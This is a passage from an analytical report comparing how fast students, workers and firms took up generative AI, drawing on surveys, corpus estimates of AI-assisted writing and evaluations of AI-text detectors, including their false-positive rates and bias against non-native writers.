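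Larger differences appear in how often American children use AI. Among those who used it, 29% of Latino, 23% of Black and 17% of White children used it for schoolwork every day. Of the children who struggle to concentrate on assignments, 56% used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of others. A survey that measured only adoption would miss these groups' heavier use.

Male and female students in RAND's survey were equally likely to use AI, but three-quarters of female students said it harmed critical thinking, compared with 59% of male students. British men were 12 percentage points more likely than women to have used AI at school before university, a slightly smaller gap than the year before.

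In HEPI's survey, students with jobs were more interested in AI than students without them. Among undergraduates who did no paid work, 12% had no interest in using AI tools, a higher share than in any group of working students, however many hours they worked. Between 23% and 38% of working students, depending on their hours, were drawn to AI by the chance to improve their skills with it, compared with 19% of those without jobs. Working students may differ in age or subject, so employment may not be the cause. Still, the difference is weak evidence that influence could also run from workplaces to students, which the graduate-channel view leaves out.

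### How fast

The logistic curve makes it possible to compare the speed of surveys that start at very different levels. If the ceiling is 100%, the speed between two surveys is

$$b = \frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\left[\ln\frac{p_2}{1 - p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1 - p_1}\right]$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, measured in years.

| Series | Change | Time between surveys | Speed |
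|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, ChatGPT for schoolwork | 13% to 26% | 1 year | 0.9 |
| Pew, after the rough correction to ChatGPT only | 26% to 48% | 1 year | 1.0 |
| College Board, high school | 79% to 84% | 4 months | 1.0 |
| RAND, high school | 49% to 63% | 7 months | 1.0 |
| RAND, middle school | 30% to 46% | 7 months | 1.2 |
| HEPI, any use for assessed work | 53% to 89% | About 1 year | 2.0 |
| HEPI, explaining concepts | 36% to 58% | About 1 year | 0.9 |
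| HEPI, any use for assessed work | 89% to 94% | About 1 year | 0.7 |

The American surveys differ by up to 35 percentage points on how many pupils use AI, but they all show adoption growing at a logistic rate of about 1 per year. At that rate, the share of pupils using AI rises by about 2 percentage points a month when it is near 50% and by about 1 point a month once it passes 80%.

The agreement is partly luck. With about 600 students in each College Board survey, the true rise could have been from under 1 percentage point to more than 9, which would put the speed between roughly 0.1 and 1.9. As a loose check, a speed of 1 starting from Pew's 54% in autumn 2025 predicts about 68% by May 2026, when Common Sense Media found 70%.

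Britain's figure of 2.0 is probably too high, because the pollster changed and the list of answers grew longer during that period. The share of students who used AI to explain concepts, a single item that HEPI asked about each time, grew at 0.9 over the same period. The change of pollster affects that figure too, but the longer list doesn't.

At a speed of 1, AI use would take about 20 months to grow from RAND's 49% to the College Board's 84%. Comparing the College Board's students with workers who had answered a question like RAND's could therefore make students appear about 20 months ahead, even if both groups used AI equally.

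The evidence suggests that AI use among American teenagers grew from about one in eight in 2023 to between half and two-thirds in late 2025, and to around 70% in spring 2026. More than half of British undergraduates had used AI for assessed work by HEPI's first survey, and nearly all had two years later. That measure is now of little use to forecasters because it can rise by only six more points. The share who put AI-generated text straight into their assessed work is 12%, so it still has plenty of room to change.

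## Whether workers and organisations followed students, and by how long

Americans in their 30s and 40s reached each level of ChatGPT use about a year after adults under 30 did. This lag more likely reflects a difference between age groups than a student lead, because it also appears among employed people. Several measures also suggest that workers began using chatbots in the same months as students.

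### Calculating the lag

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the share of American adults who used ChatGPT in four surveys:

| Fieldwork | 18 to 29 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 23 July 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 7 to 11 February 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 24 February to 2 March 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 17 to 23 February 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

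Most levels fall between two surveys, so their dates have to be estimated. If use rose in a straight line from $p_1$ at time $t_1$ to $p_2$ at time $t_2$, a group reached level $p$ at

$$t(p) = t_1 + \frac{p - p_1}{p_2 - p_1}\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

The under-30s were at 33% on 20 July 2023, the midpoint of the first survey. People aged 30 to 49 went from 27% on 9 February 2024 to 41% on 27 February 2025, a rise of 14 points in 384 days. They needed six of those points to reach 33%, which takes 165 days and gives 23 July 2024. So they were a year and three days behind. The same steps give the other rows:

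| Level | Under-30s reached it | 30-to-49s reached it | Lag | 50-to-64s reached it | Lag behind 30-to-49s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | July 2023 | July 2024 | 12 months | October 2025 | 15 months |
| 37% | October 2023 | November 2024 | 13 months | February 2026 | 15 months |
| 41% | December 2023 | February 2025 | 14 months | Not by February 2026 | |
| 50% | August 2024 | October 2025 | 14 months | Not by February 2026 | |
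| 55% | December 2024 | February 2026 | 14 months | Not by February 2026 | |

These lags are approximate. In the 2026 survey, the margin of error was 4.3 percentage points for under-30s and 2.6 for people aged 30 to 49. Both groups were gaining about 14 points a year, so if the earlier surveys had similar margins, a 14-month lag could be anywhere from about 10 to 18 months.

Pew also changed its question in 2026. Until then it asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, and counted people who hadn't heard of it as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone which of several chatbots they "ever use". Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped would say yes to the old question and probably no to the new one. If the new wording lowered the figures, people aged 30 to 49 reached 50% earlier than the table shows, and their lag at that level was shorter. Their lags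 at 33%, 37% and 41% don't depend on the 2026 survey.

The 14-month lag may already be disappearing, and a forecast that treated it as constant would soon have been wrong. The under-30s gained only 3 points between 2025 and 2026, perhaps partly because of the new wording. If people aged 30 to 49 kept gaining 14 points a year, they reached the younger group's 61% around July 2026, only five months later. In the Pew report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of under-30s and 61% of people aged 30 to 49 used chatbots of any kind, and they describe the two groups as on a par.

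### A lag between ages

Pew's figures don't separate students from other under-30s. If a third of under-30s were students, the 58% who had used ChatGPT in early 2025 could include 80% of students and 47% of non-students. Young non-students would then have been only about five months ahead of people aged 30 to 49, and students would account for most of the lag between the two age groups. Usage could equally have been 58% among both students and non-students, in which case being a student made no difference.

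Two other patterns in Pew's data make the second possibility more plausible. The first is the lag between older age groups, shown in the last column of the table above. People aged 30 to 49, few of whom are students, were 15 months ahead of people aged 50 to 64, who were nearly two years ahead of people aged 65 and over. Studying can hardly explain either lag.

Older workers also followed younger ones by roughly a year. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* reports that 31% of employed under-30s had used ChatGPT at work by February 2024. Pew's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* puts employed people aged 30 to 49 at 30% a year later. Some of the younger workers were also studying, but Pew doesn't say how many. By February 2026 this gap had closed, with roughly four in ten workers in each group using chatbots for work.

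Education made at least as much difference as youth. In early 2025, 45% of workers with a postgraduate degree had used ChatGPT at work, compared with 38% of workers under 30 and 17% of those with a high school education or less. Most people with postgraduate degrees must have finished studying before ChatGPT existed, so they can't have started using it as students.

### Schoolwork and office work in the same years

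A more direct comparison sets teenagers' use for schoolwork beside adults' use for work. Pew has asked about both, though at different times of year. The share of workers who had used ChatGPT for work was 8% in March 2023, 12% that July (a figure that HR Dive reports), 20% in February 2024 and 28% a year after that. In February 2026, 38% used some chatbot for work. Straight-line interpolation gives estimates for the autumns when Pew surveyed teens:

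| | Teens, for schoolwork | Workers, for work |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023, ChatGPT | 13% | About 15% |
| Autumn 2024, ChatGPT | 26% | About 25% |
| Autumn 2025, any chatbot | 54% | 34% to 38% |

AI use rose among both teens and workers for the first two years, and teens had no measurable lead until 2025. Interpolating between the last two surveys of teens suggests that their use passed 38% around March 2025, nearly a year before workers' use did, but the earlier survey asked about ChatGPT and the later one about any chatbot.

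The gap between teens and workers is larger when measured by how much of their work they do with AI. In Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*, 21% of workers said in September 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% eleven months earlier. Cimini's *Pew*, an article on the survey, divides the 21% into 19% who said "some" and 2% who said "all or most". Among teens that autumn, 21% did some of their schoolwork with chatbots and 10% did all or most of it. Moderate use was therefore similar in the two groups, but heavy use was five times as common among teens. At that pace of growth, workers would need almost two more years to match the teens' total of 31%.

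None of these figures covers university students, who may well have adopted AI earlier than schoolchildren. In Britain, they were clearly ahead of workers. HEPI's 2024 report found that 53% of undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) cites research showing that the share of British workers using AI software at work rose from 15% to 24% between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nearly all undergraduates write for their courses, while the workforce includes bus drivers and cleaners. The lead time also can't be calculated until a comparable survey finds that 53% of British workers use AI.

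### The American tracker

The best record of AI use at work is the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick, Blandin and Deming have used to ask about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Each quarter they survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, recruited by the survey company Qualtrics from people who signed up online. They copy the wording of the government's monthly employment survey where they can, then weight the responses to match its results on age, education, employment and other characteristics. Their estimates of ChatGPT use agree closely with those from surveys that sample addresses at random, even though online volunteers might be unusually keen on software.

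*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) reports the share of employed respondents who answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share was 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024, 31.0% in the next quarter and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The early dip is probably noise, since with roughly 3,500 employed people in each round, two surveys could differ by about 2 points even if nothing had changed. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) adds that an estimated 2.2% of all work hours were saved in the latest round.

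Workers in the tracker have a speed of 0.3 to 0.4 on the logistic measure, depending on whether one starts before or after the dip, compared with about 1 for American students. But in Pew's surveys, use of ChatGPT at work grew at about 0.8 between March 2023 and early 2025, close to the 0.9 for teens' schoolwork. So workers started at nearly the same pace and then slowed, either because the remaining workers are harder to persuade or because use at work will level off well below 100%. Under both explanations, the lag between students and workers gets longer at higher levels of use, so it can't be given as a single number.

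Adults' use of AI at home may be a better guide to their use at work than anything students do. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, a companion series by the same economists, reports personal use of 45.9% in the second quarter of 2025. Work use reached almost the same level, 45.2%, a year later. The two shares have different bases, since the first includes people without jobs, but personal use still appears to be about a year ahead of work use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows total use, for any purpose, rising from 44.6% to 61.8% over the life of the tracker.

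The tracker also supplies the data for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the 2026 study that compared workers' AI use with exposure scores. The tracker's survey asks people to type in their job title, then shows them the ten most important activities listed for that occupation in a government database. Respondents tick the activities they do, and then those for which they regularly use AI. Each activity's rate of AI use is the share of people who do it that regularly use AI for it.

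Bick and colleagues call the result "widespread but shallow". Four in five occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six is above 70%. Two in five tasks are above 20%, and none is above 70%. Data analysis, interpretation and writing have the highest rates, and manual work and personal services have the lowest.

This partly supports both sides. Students also do the tasks at the top of the list, as the preview view would predict. But for each of these tasks, at least 30% of the workers who do it don't regularly use AI for it, whereas only 6% of British undergraduates have never used AI for assessed work. Some of the difference arises because the worker figure measures regular use for one task, while the student figure measures any use across a whole course.

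### Why worker surveys disagree

In August and early September 2025, three American surveys gave very different figures for AI use at work. Pew found 21%, the tracker 37%, and the polling company Gallup 45%. The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job* says Gallup counted anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. Only 23% used it several times a week or more, and 10% used it daily. Pew's question was stricter because it asked whether AI does some of a person's work. An accountant who has a chatbot reword one email a month uses AI for her job, but she probably wouldn't say it does some of her work.

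Gallup's series began in the second quarter of 2023, when 21% of employees used AI at least occasionally. Pew's figure for teens that autumn was 13%. Gallup asked about AI in general, so some of those workers may have meant older software, but the figure is another reason to doubt that workers followed students. More recently, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported a study by Gallup and two nonprofit groups in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly.

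European workers were further behind. Henseke used a 2024 face-to-face survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, conducted mostly in the first half of the year. Only 12% used generative AI for their jobs, and national rates ranged from under 3% to about 25%. Use rose with an occupation's exposure to AI, and it rose more steeply among workers who had degrees, did more abstract work or had a say in how their workplace was run. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, put more weight on employers. They link differences in adoption between Europe and the United States, and within Europe, to who the workers are, what kinds of firms employ them and whether those firms encourage AI use.

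The findings of Henseke and Bick's team suggest that students' lead over workers would vary a lot between countries, since it depends on employers and jobs that students don't have. If the lead were the same everywhere, an eightfold difference in worker adoption between countries should come with a large difference in student adoption. Testing that would take student surveys with the same questions in each country.

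### Why firms appear to lag their own staff

Official figures for businesses are lower still. In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of American firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail.

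*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three figures from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. These can all be true because they measure different things. For example, an economy might consist of nine shops with 10 staff each and an insurance company with 910. If only the insurer has adopted AI and a third of its staff use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 91% of people work at a firm that has, and about 30% of workers use it. Employment in the US is also concentrated in a few firms, with fewer than 1% of firms employing 56% of workers.

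Allen thinks such differences in what the surveys count are probably the main reason for the disagreement, but they can't explain all of it. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census Bureau's survey by employment, the share rises only from 18% to 32%. That is still 46 points below the 78% in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives. Allen's other explanations must therefore matter a great deal. Executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI, and about a tenth of Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses it.

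Question wording also affects estimates of adoption by firms. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", which leaves out uses such as a manager drafting emails. On that question, adoption rose from about 6% to just under 10% in the year to September 2025. The Bureau then asked about use in "any business function", and by December the figure was 18%. A chart that joined the two series would therefore exaggerate the growth in adoption that autumn.

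A firm counts as a user if one department uses AI, so comparing the share of firms with the share of pupils would give a meaningless lead time. The right counterpart to a firm is a school or university. The number of business functions that use AI is a better sign of how far an institution depends on it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three functions or fewer.

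### AI-assisted text in complaints, press releases and job adverts

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined documents rather than surveys, which rely on what people say about themselves. It estimated how much of a large body of text AI had written or substantially changed, without identifying which individual documents involved AI.

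The method relies on the fact that AI models favour some words more than people do. Suppose a certain word appears in 1% of sentences by people and 9% of sentences by AI. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new batch, the batch is 2 points of the way along an 8-point range, so AI accounts for about 25% of it. One word would give a very noisy answer, so the researchers use many. They choose the share $\alpha$ that makes the whole batch most likely:

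$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{\alpha} \sum_i \log\big[(1-\alpha)\,P_{human}(x_i) + \alpha\,P_{AI}(x_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a sentence, and the two probabilities come from word counts in human-written and AI-written text. The human text predates ChatGPT. To get comparable AI text, the researchers had a model reduce real documents to bullet points and then expand them again.

They tested the method on mixtures with known shares of AI text, from 0% to 25%. Its estimates were always slightly too high, but within 3.3 percentage points of the true share. For complaints, the method estimated 17.1% when the true share was 15%. In real use, it also misses AI text that a person has heavily edited, which lowers its estimates.

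| Documents | Early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 15.3% in August 2023 | 17.7% in August 2024 |
| Press releases on Newswire | 24.3% in December 2023 | 23.8% in September 2024 |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | 16.4% in December 2023 | 16.5% in September 2024 |
| LinkedIn job adverts from small firms | 6% to 10% in July 2023 | Level or slightly lower in October 2023 |
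| United Nations press releases | 10.1% in the third quarter of 2023 | 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024 |

AI text began to surge in complaints and company press releases three to four months after ChatGPT's release, or around March 2023. Chegg reported growing student interest in ChatGPT from that month, and Pew found that 8% of workers were already using it on the job in the same month. For writing, student use looks like a coincident indicator of wider adoption, because press offices took up AI at the same time.

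Companies may even have been ahead of students in putting AI text into finished documents. By the end of 2023, AI had helped write a sixth to a quarter of the text on the two press-release services, while HEPI's 2024 report found only 3% of British undergraduates putting AI-generated text directly into assessed work. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Liang and colleagues measured text, including human drafts that AI had substantially rewritten, while HEPI counted students who admitted to something their universities may punish.

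Among small firms, younger companies also used more AI in their adverts. AI accounted for 14.1% of the text from those founded after 2015 and 4.0% from those founded before 1980. Across all firms, including the large ones that post most adverts, the figure was only 3% to 4%. AI's share of complaint text was slightly higher in areas where fewer people have degrees (19.9% against 17.4%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the habit spread from universities.

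The levelling-off after 2023 is hard to interpret. Use of ChatGPT at work rose from 20% to 28% over the following year in Pew's surveys, so adoption as a whole had not stopped. Perhaps nearly all the press officers who wanted AI had it by then, or newer models may write in ways that the word counts miss. Liang and colleagues checked the second explanation by building the AI word counts from a model released in August 2024, and the estimates for press releases were only slightly higher. That makes it less likely, at least for text that people leave unedited.

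### Would student data have improved a forecast?

A leading indicator must improve on a forecast from the worker series alone. The simplest such forecast assumes that next quarter's change will equal the last one. Adding student data gives

$$\hat{w}_{t+1} = w_t + (w_t - w_{t-1}) + c\,(s_t - s_{t-1})$$

where $w$ is the share of workers using AI for their jobs, $s$ is the share of students using it for schoolwork, and $c$ is the weight on students. If $c$ is zero, students add nothing. The tracker's eight quarters allow six forecasts with $c$ at zero:

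| Quarter | Forecast from workers alone | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 28.7% | 32.7% | 4.0 too low |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 34.5% | 35.1% | 0.6 too low |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 37.4% | 37.4% | Under 0.1 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 39.6% | 40.7% | 1.1 too low |
| First quarter of 2026 | 44.1% | 43.4% | 0.7 too high |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 46.1% | 45.2% | 0.9 too high |

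The first forecast is far too low because it extends the early dip. Rising student use might have been a sign that the dip wasn't real, but so was the rise in the tracker's own figure for total AI use, from 44.6% to 46.3% in the same quarter. The other five forecasts use the same crude method but are off by only about 0.7 points on average. That is less than the sampling error in a single round of the tracker, which is about 1.6 points either way, so even perfect student data could hardly have improved them.

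Student data might improve forecasts more over a longer horizon, but the apparent improvement depends heavily on which forecast they are compared with. In the second quarter of 2025, a forecaster who assumed the latest quarterly change would repeat each quarter for a year would have predicted 44.4% for mid-2026, less than a percentage point below the actual 45.2%. A forecaster who used the average change since the tracker began would have predicted 37.5%, because the early dip lowers the average. Almost any rising series would seem to improve on that second forecast.

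There is also too little student data to estimate $c$. Pew surveys teens annually, so the tracker's lifetime covers only two readings, and therefore one change. The teen figure rose from 26% in autumn 2024 to 54% a year later, but growth in work use then slowed from 3.4 points in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.7 and 1.8 in the next two quarters. The simple forecasts for 2026 were already too high, so raising them because of the teen data would have made them less accurate. The effect could still appear later if workers are a year or more behind.

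Pew published its autumn 2025 results on 24 February 2026, so a forecaster who waited for them would also have lost four or five months of any lead.

A researcher could fill the gaps with other student surveys, or interpolate between the annual ones, and would probably find a high correlation with worker adoption, but this would be very little evidence that workers follow students. Even the quarter numbers 1 to 8 have a correlation of 0.95 with AI use at work, because both go up. To tell a real signal from a shared trend, researchers would need to see student use speed up or slow down several times, with workers following each time. The eight quarters of data show nearly steady growth, with no such changes.

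Forecasters can also predict adult adoption from data on adults rather than students. The same survey reports adults' personal use every quarter, so forecasters don't have to assume that teenagers' schoolwork resembles office work. They can also ask firms about their plans. Allen notes that around 9% of American firms said at the start of 2025 that they expected to be using AI within six months, and adoption was in line with that by the end of June.

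Comparing more places would help answer this question sooner than waiting for more years of data. OpenAI has compared ChatGPT use among 18-to-24-year-olds across American states, and the tracker's questions could in principle produce a figure for workers in each state. Researchers could then check whether AI use at work grew faster after 2024 in states where more young people used ChatGPT that year, adjusting for how many workers already used AI. They would also have to adjust for education and the mix of jobs, since a state with many software companies would probably have high use among both young people and workers. They would need a much larger survey, because 5,000 people across fifty states is only about a hundred in each.

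## Detecting AI-written work in schools, and the same problem elsewhere

Word frequencies can show roughly how much of a large batch of press releases came from AI, but a teacher has to judge one essay at a time, and a wrong judgement can harm an honest student. Many schools and universities therefore adopted AI-text detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a passage. The best detectors are now far more accurate than those of 2023, but some universities have switched theirs off.

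If students take up AI before workers and institutions do, editors, judges and employers should have faced this problem after teachers did. Editors and judges faced it within about six months. Employers may have been slower to object to AI-written applications, but there is little evidence about them.

### How detectors work

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Some detectors run an essay through such a model and check how probable its words were. The usual summary is perplexity:

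$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to word $i$, based on the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity is some evidence of AI, but a person who writes plain, predictable sentences also gets a low score. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in June 2026, says one of them, GPTZero, relies on perplexity and on how much it varies through the text.

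Other detectors are classifiers that developers train on human and AI texts without specifying which differences to look for. Pangram and Originality.ai, the other two detectors that Epoch AI tested, work this way. Such classifiers can pick up subtler patterns than perplexity-based detectors can, but they may fail on kinds of writing, or on AI models, that were missing from the training examples.

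A watermark is a pattern that an AI company adds to its model's text. In one well-known scheme, software uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each new word, and the model favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a program that has the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person writing 200 words would use about 100 green ones and almost never reach 150. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, report that this scheme can catch 99.8% of AI text while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written news articles.

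Watermarks do little good unless every major AI company uses them, because students can otherwise use a model without one. OpenAI hasn't released one for its text. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), one reason the company has given is that it worries a watermark could stigmatise people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

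Records of the writing process give some evidence of how a student worked, whereas a detector's score is direct evidence only that the text resembles AI writing. A word processor's version history can show an essay growing over three evenings, with false starts and deletions, or appearing all at once. Neither pattern is conclusive, since a student may paste in their own draft from another program or retype a chatbot's answer. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a text can resemble AI writing without having come from AI, and that neither resemblance nor AI origin certifies who wrote it under what conditions.

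### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any detector that sees only the finished text:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, scored 0.66 on the company's "challenge set" of difficult texts, according to The Decoder.

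$TV$ is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart human and AI writing are:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\left|P_H(x) - P_A(x)\right|$$

$P_H(x)$ is the probability that a human writer produces the text $x$, and $P_A(x)$ is the probability that the AI does. $TV$ is 0 if these probabilities match for every text, and 1 if no text could come from both writers.

The bound follows because $TV$ is also the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so a detector that flags a share $f$ of human texts can flag at most $f + TV$ of AI texts, up to 100%. Plotting that maximum against $f$ and taking the area underneath gives the formula.

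When $TV$ is 0.1, AUROC can't exceed 0.595, and a school that tolerates false flags on 1% of human essays will catch at most 11% of AI ones. When $TV$ is 0.9, AUROC can reach 0.995. The limit on detection therefore depends on how different the two kinds of writing are. Sadasivan and colleagues expected the difference to shrink as models improved, and estimated that it was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model.

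Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can make up for a small difference by seeing more text. For a large number $n$ of independent samples from the same source, roughly

$$TV_n \approx 1 - e^{-nI}$$

where $I$ is a positive number as long as human and AI writing differ at all. As $n$ grows, $TV_n$ approaches 1 and so does the best possible AUROC.

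Suppose 55% of a chatbot's sentences contain a dash, compared with 45% of a person's. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a detector that counts dashes will be right 55% of the time on one sentence, about 71% on a 30-sentence essay and 98% on 400 sentences. (The example treats sentences as independent, which they aren't quite.)

Schnell notes that the two results don't conflict, because one concerns human and AI writing becoming more alike and the other concerns gathering more evidence while they still differ. But gathering more evidence helps some people more than others. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account with many posts from one source. A teacher can pool a student's eight essays, but that won't help much if AI wrote only one of them.

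A detector's measured error rates also give a minimum for $TV$, the distance between human and AI writing, because $TV$ is at least the share of AI texts caught minus the share of human texts wrongly flagged. OpenAI's 2023 detector implied a $TV$ of at least 0.17. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages that models wrote from a simple prompt and flagged none of 495 human ones, so $TV$ must be close to 1 for such passages of about 500 words. When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram caught 90%. The theorem is correct, but for now it allows almost perfect detection of undisguised AI text.

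### One thousand essays

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text!* reported that the company's 2023 detector caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if 1,000 students each handed in an essay and AI wrote 200 of them, the detector would flag 52 of the AI essays (26% of 200) and 72 of the human ones (9% of 800). More than half of the flagged students would be innocent, and the detector would miss 148 AI essays.

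In general, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of essays that AI wrote, $s$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is its false positive rate, the share of human essays that it wrongly flags. The table repeats the calculation with the rates that Epoch AI measured in June 2026.

| Detector and type of AI text | AI essays flagged, of 200 | Human essays flagged, of 800 | Flags that are right |
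|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector, 2023 | 52 | 72 | 42% |
| Originality.ai, simple prompt | 199 | 31 | 87% |
| Originality.ai, imitated style | 164 | 31 | 84% |
| Pangram, simple prompt | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| Pangram, imitated style | 180 | 0 | 100% |

A detector that wrongly flagged none of the 495 passages could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%, which would mean five innocent students flagged here. The estimate of 31 for Originality.ai may be too high for schoolwork, though, because 16 of its 19 false positives were on fiction.

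The result also depends on how many students cheat. If AI had written only 20 of the 1,000 essays, Originality.ai would flag all 20 and about 38 human ones, so roughly two-thirds of its flags would be false. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence when few students cheat, and a teacher rarely knows how many do.

### Human markers

In summer 2023, staff at the University of Reading marked 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 and raised concerns about four of them, mentioning AI in only two cases. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers submitted the scripts, almost entirely unedited, through 33 fake student accounts for take-home exams in five psychology modules. The markers didn't know about the study and also had 1,134 scripts from real students to mark. The AI scripts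 scored on average half a degree classification higher than the students' scripts, although three essays for a final-year module scored lower than the students' work.

The marking system had no AI detector, so the experiment tested only the human markers. The results also don't show how often the markers wrongly suspected real students.

People do better when someone asks them to look for AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers each rated up to 100 application essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written, and achieved an AUROC of 0.70. eSchool News (2025) describes a study that compared five detectors with five people who had long experience of AI and language analysis. Only Pangram, which was 99.3% accurate on AI-generated articles, beat all five people.

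### Non-native writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) raised an early and influential objection to detectors in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on essays written by people, 91 of them for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 by American 13- and 14-year-olds. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

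Liang and colleagues suspected that low perplexity explained the errors, because non-native writers often use a smaller vocabulary. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to 12%, even though AI had now helped write them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose to 57%.

Evidence from 2026 shows that this result no longer holds for the best commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Among applications from the three years before ChatGPT could have affected them, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from an average of only 0.8% of applicants, and the rate was no higher for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. These applicants probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate, but that can hardly explain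 a fall from 61% to below 1%.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 free, publicly available AI detectors on manuscripts by non-native writers. The manuscripts came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers. On documents from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100%. After a human editor corrected the writing, one detector's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 25% to 32%.

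This spread is a reason to be careful with averages. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research on medical students, reports that across six experiments, detectors wrongly flagged a median of 55.7% of writing by non-native speakers and 3.2% of writing by native speakers. Such medians depend mostly on which detectors the experiments used.

Even when a detector's error rate is low, a student's chance of being falsely flagged grows over a degree. GPTZero flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of individual application essays written before ChatGPT. At 0.2%, a student who writes 40 essays without AI has about an 8% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are random.

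### Which detectors, and which texts

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching versions of each passage written by four AI models. The ranges below cover six kinds of text, and those for missed AI text also cover all four models.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
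|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 2% |
| Originality.ai | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 7% |
| RoBERTa, a free detector trained on GPT-2 text | 31% to 78% | 0.5% to 51% |

The passages were news articles, blog posts, novel excerpts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews, but not student essays. Jabarian and Imas also chose the cut-off score that suited each detector best on each kind of text. Pangram's cut-off was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A school can't tune a detector this way because it doesn't know which essays are AI-written. However, Pangram also did well with fixed cut-offs, and Epoch AI later got similar results with the detectors' default settings.

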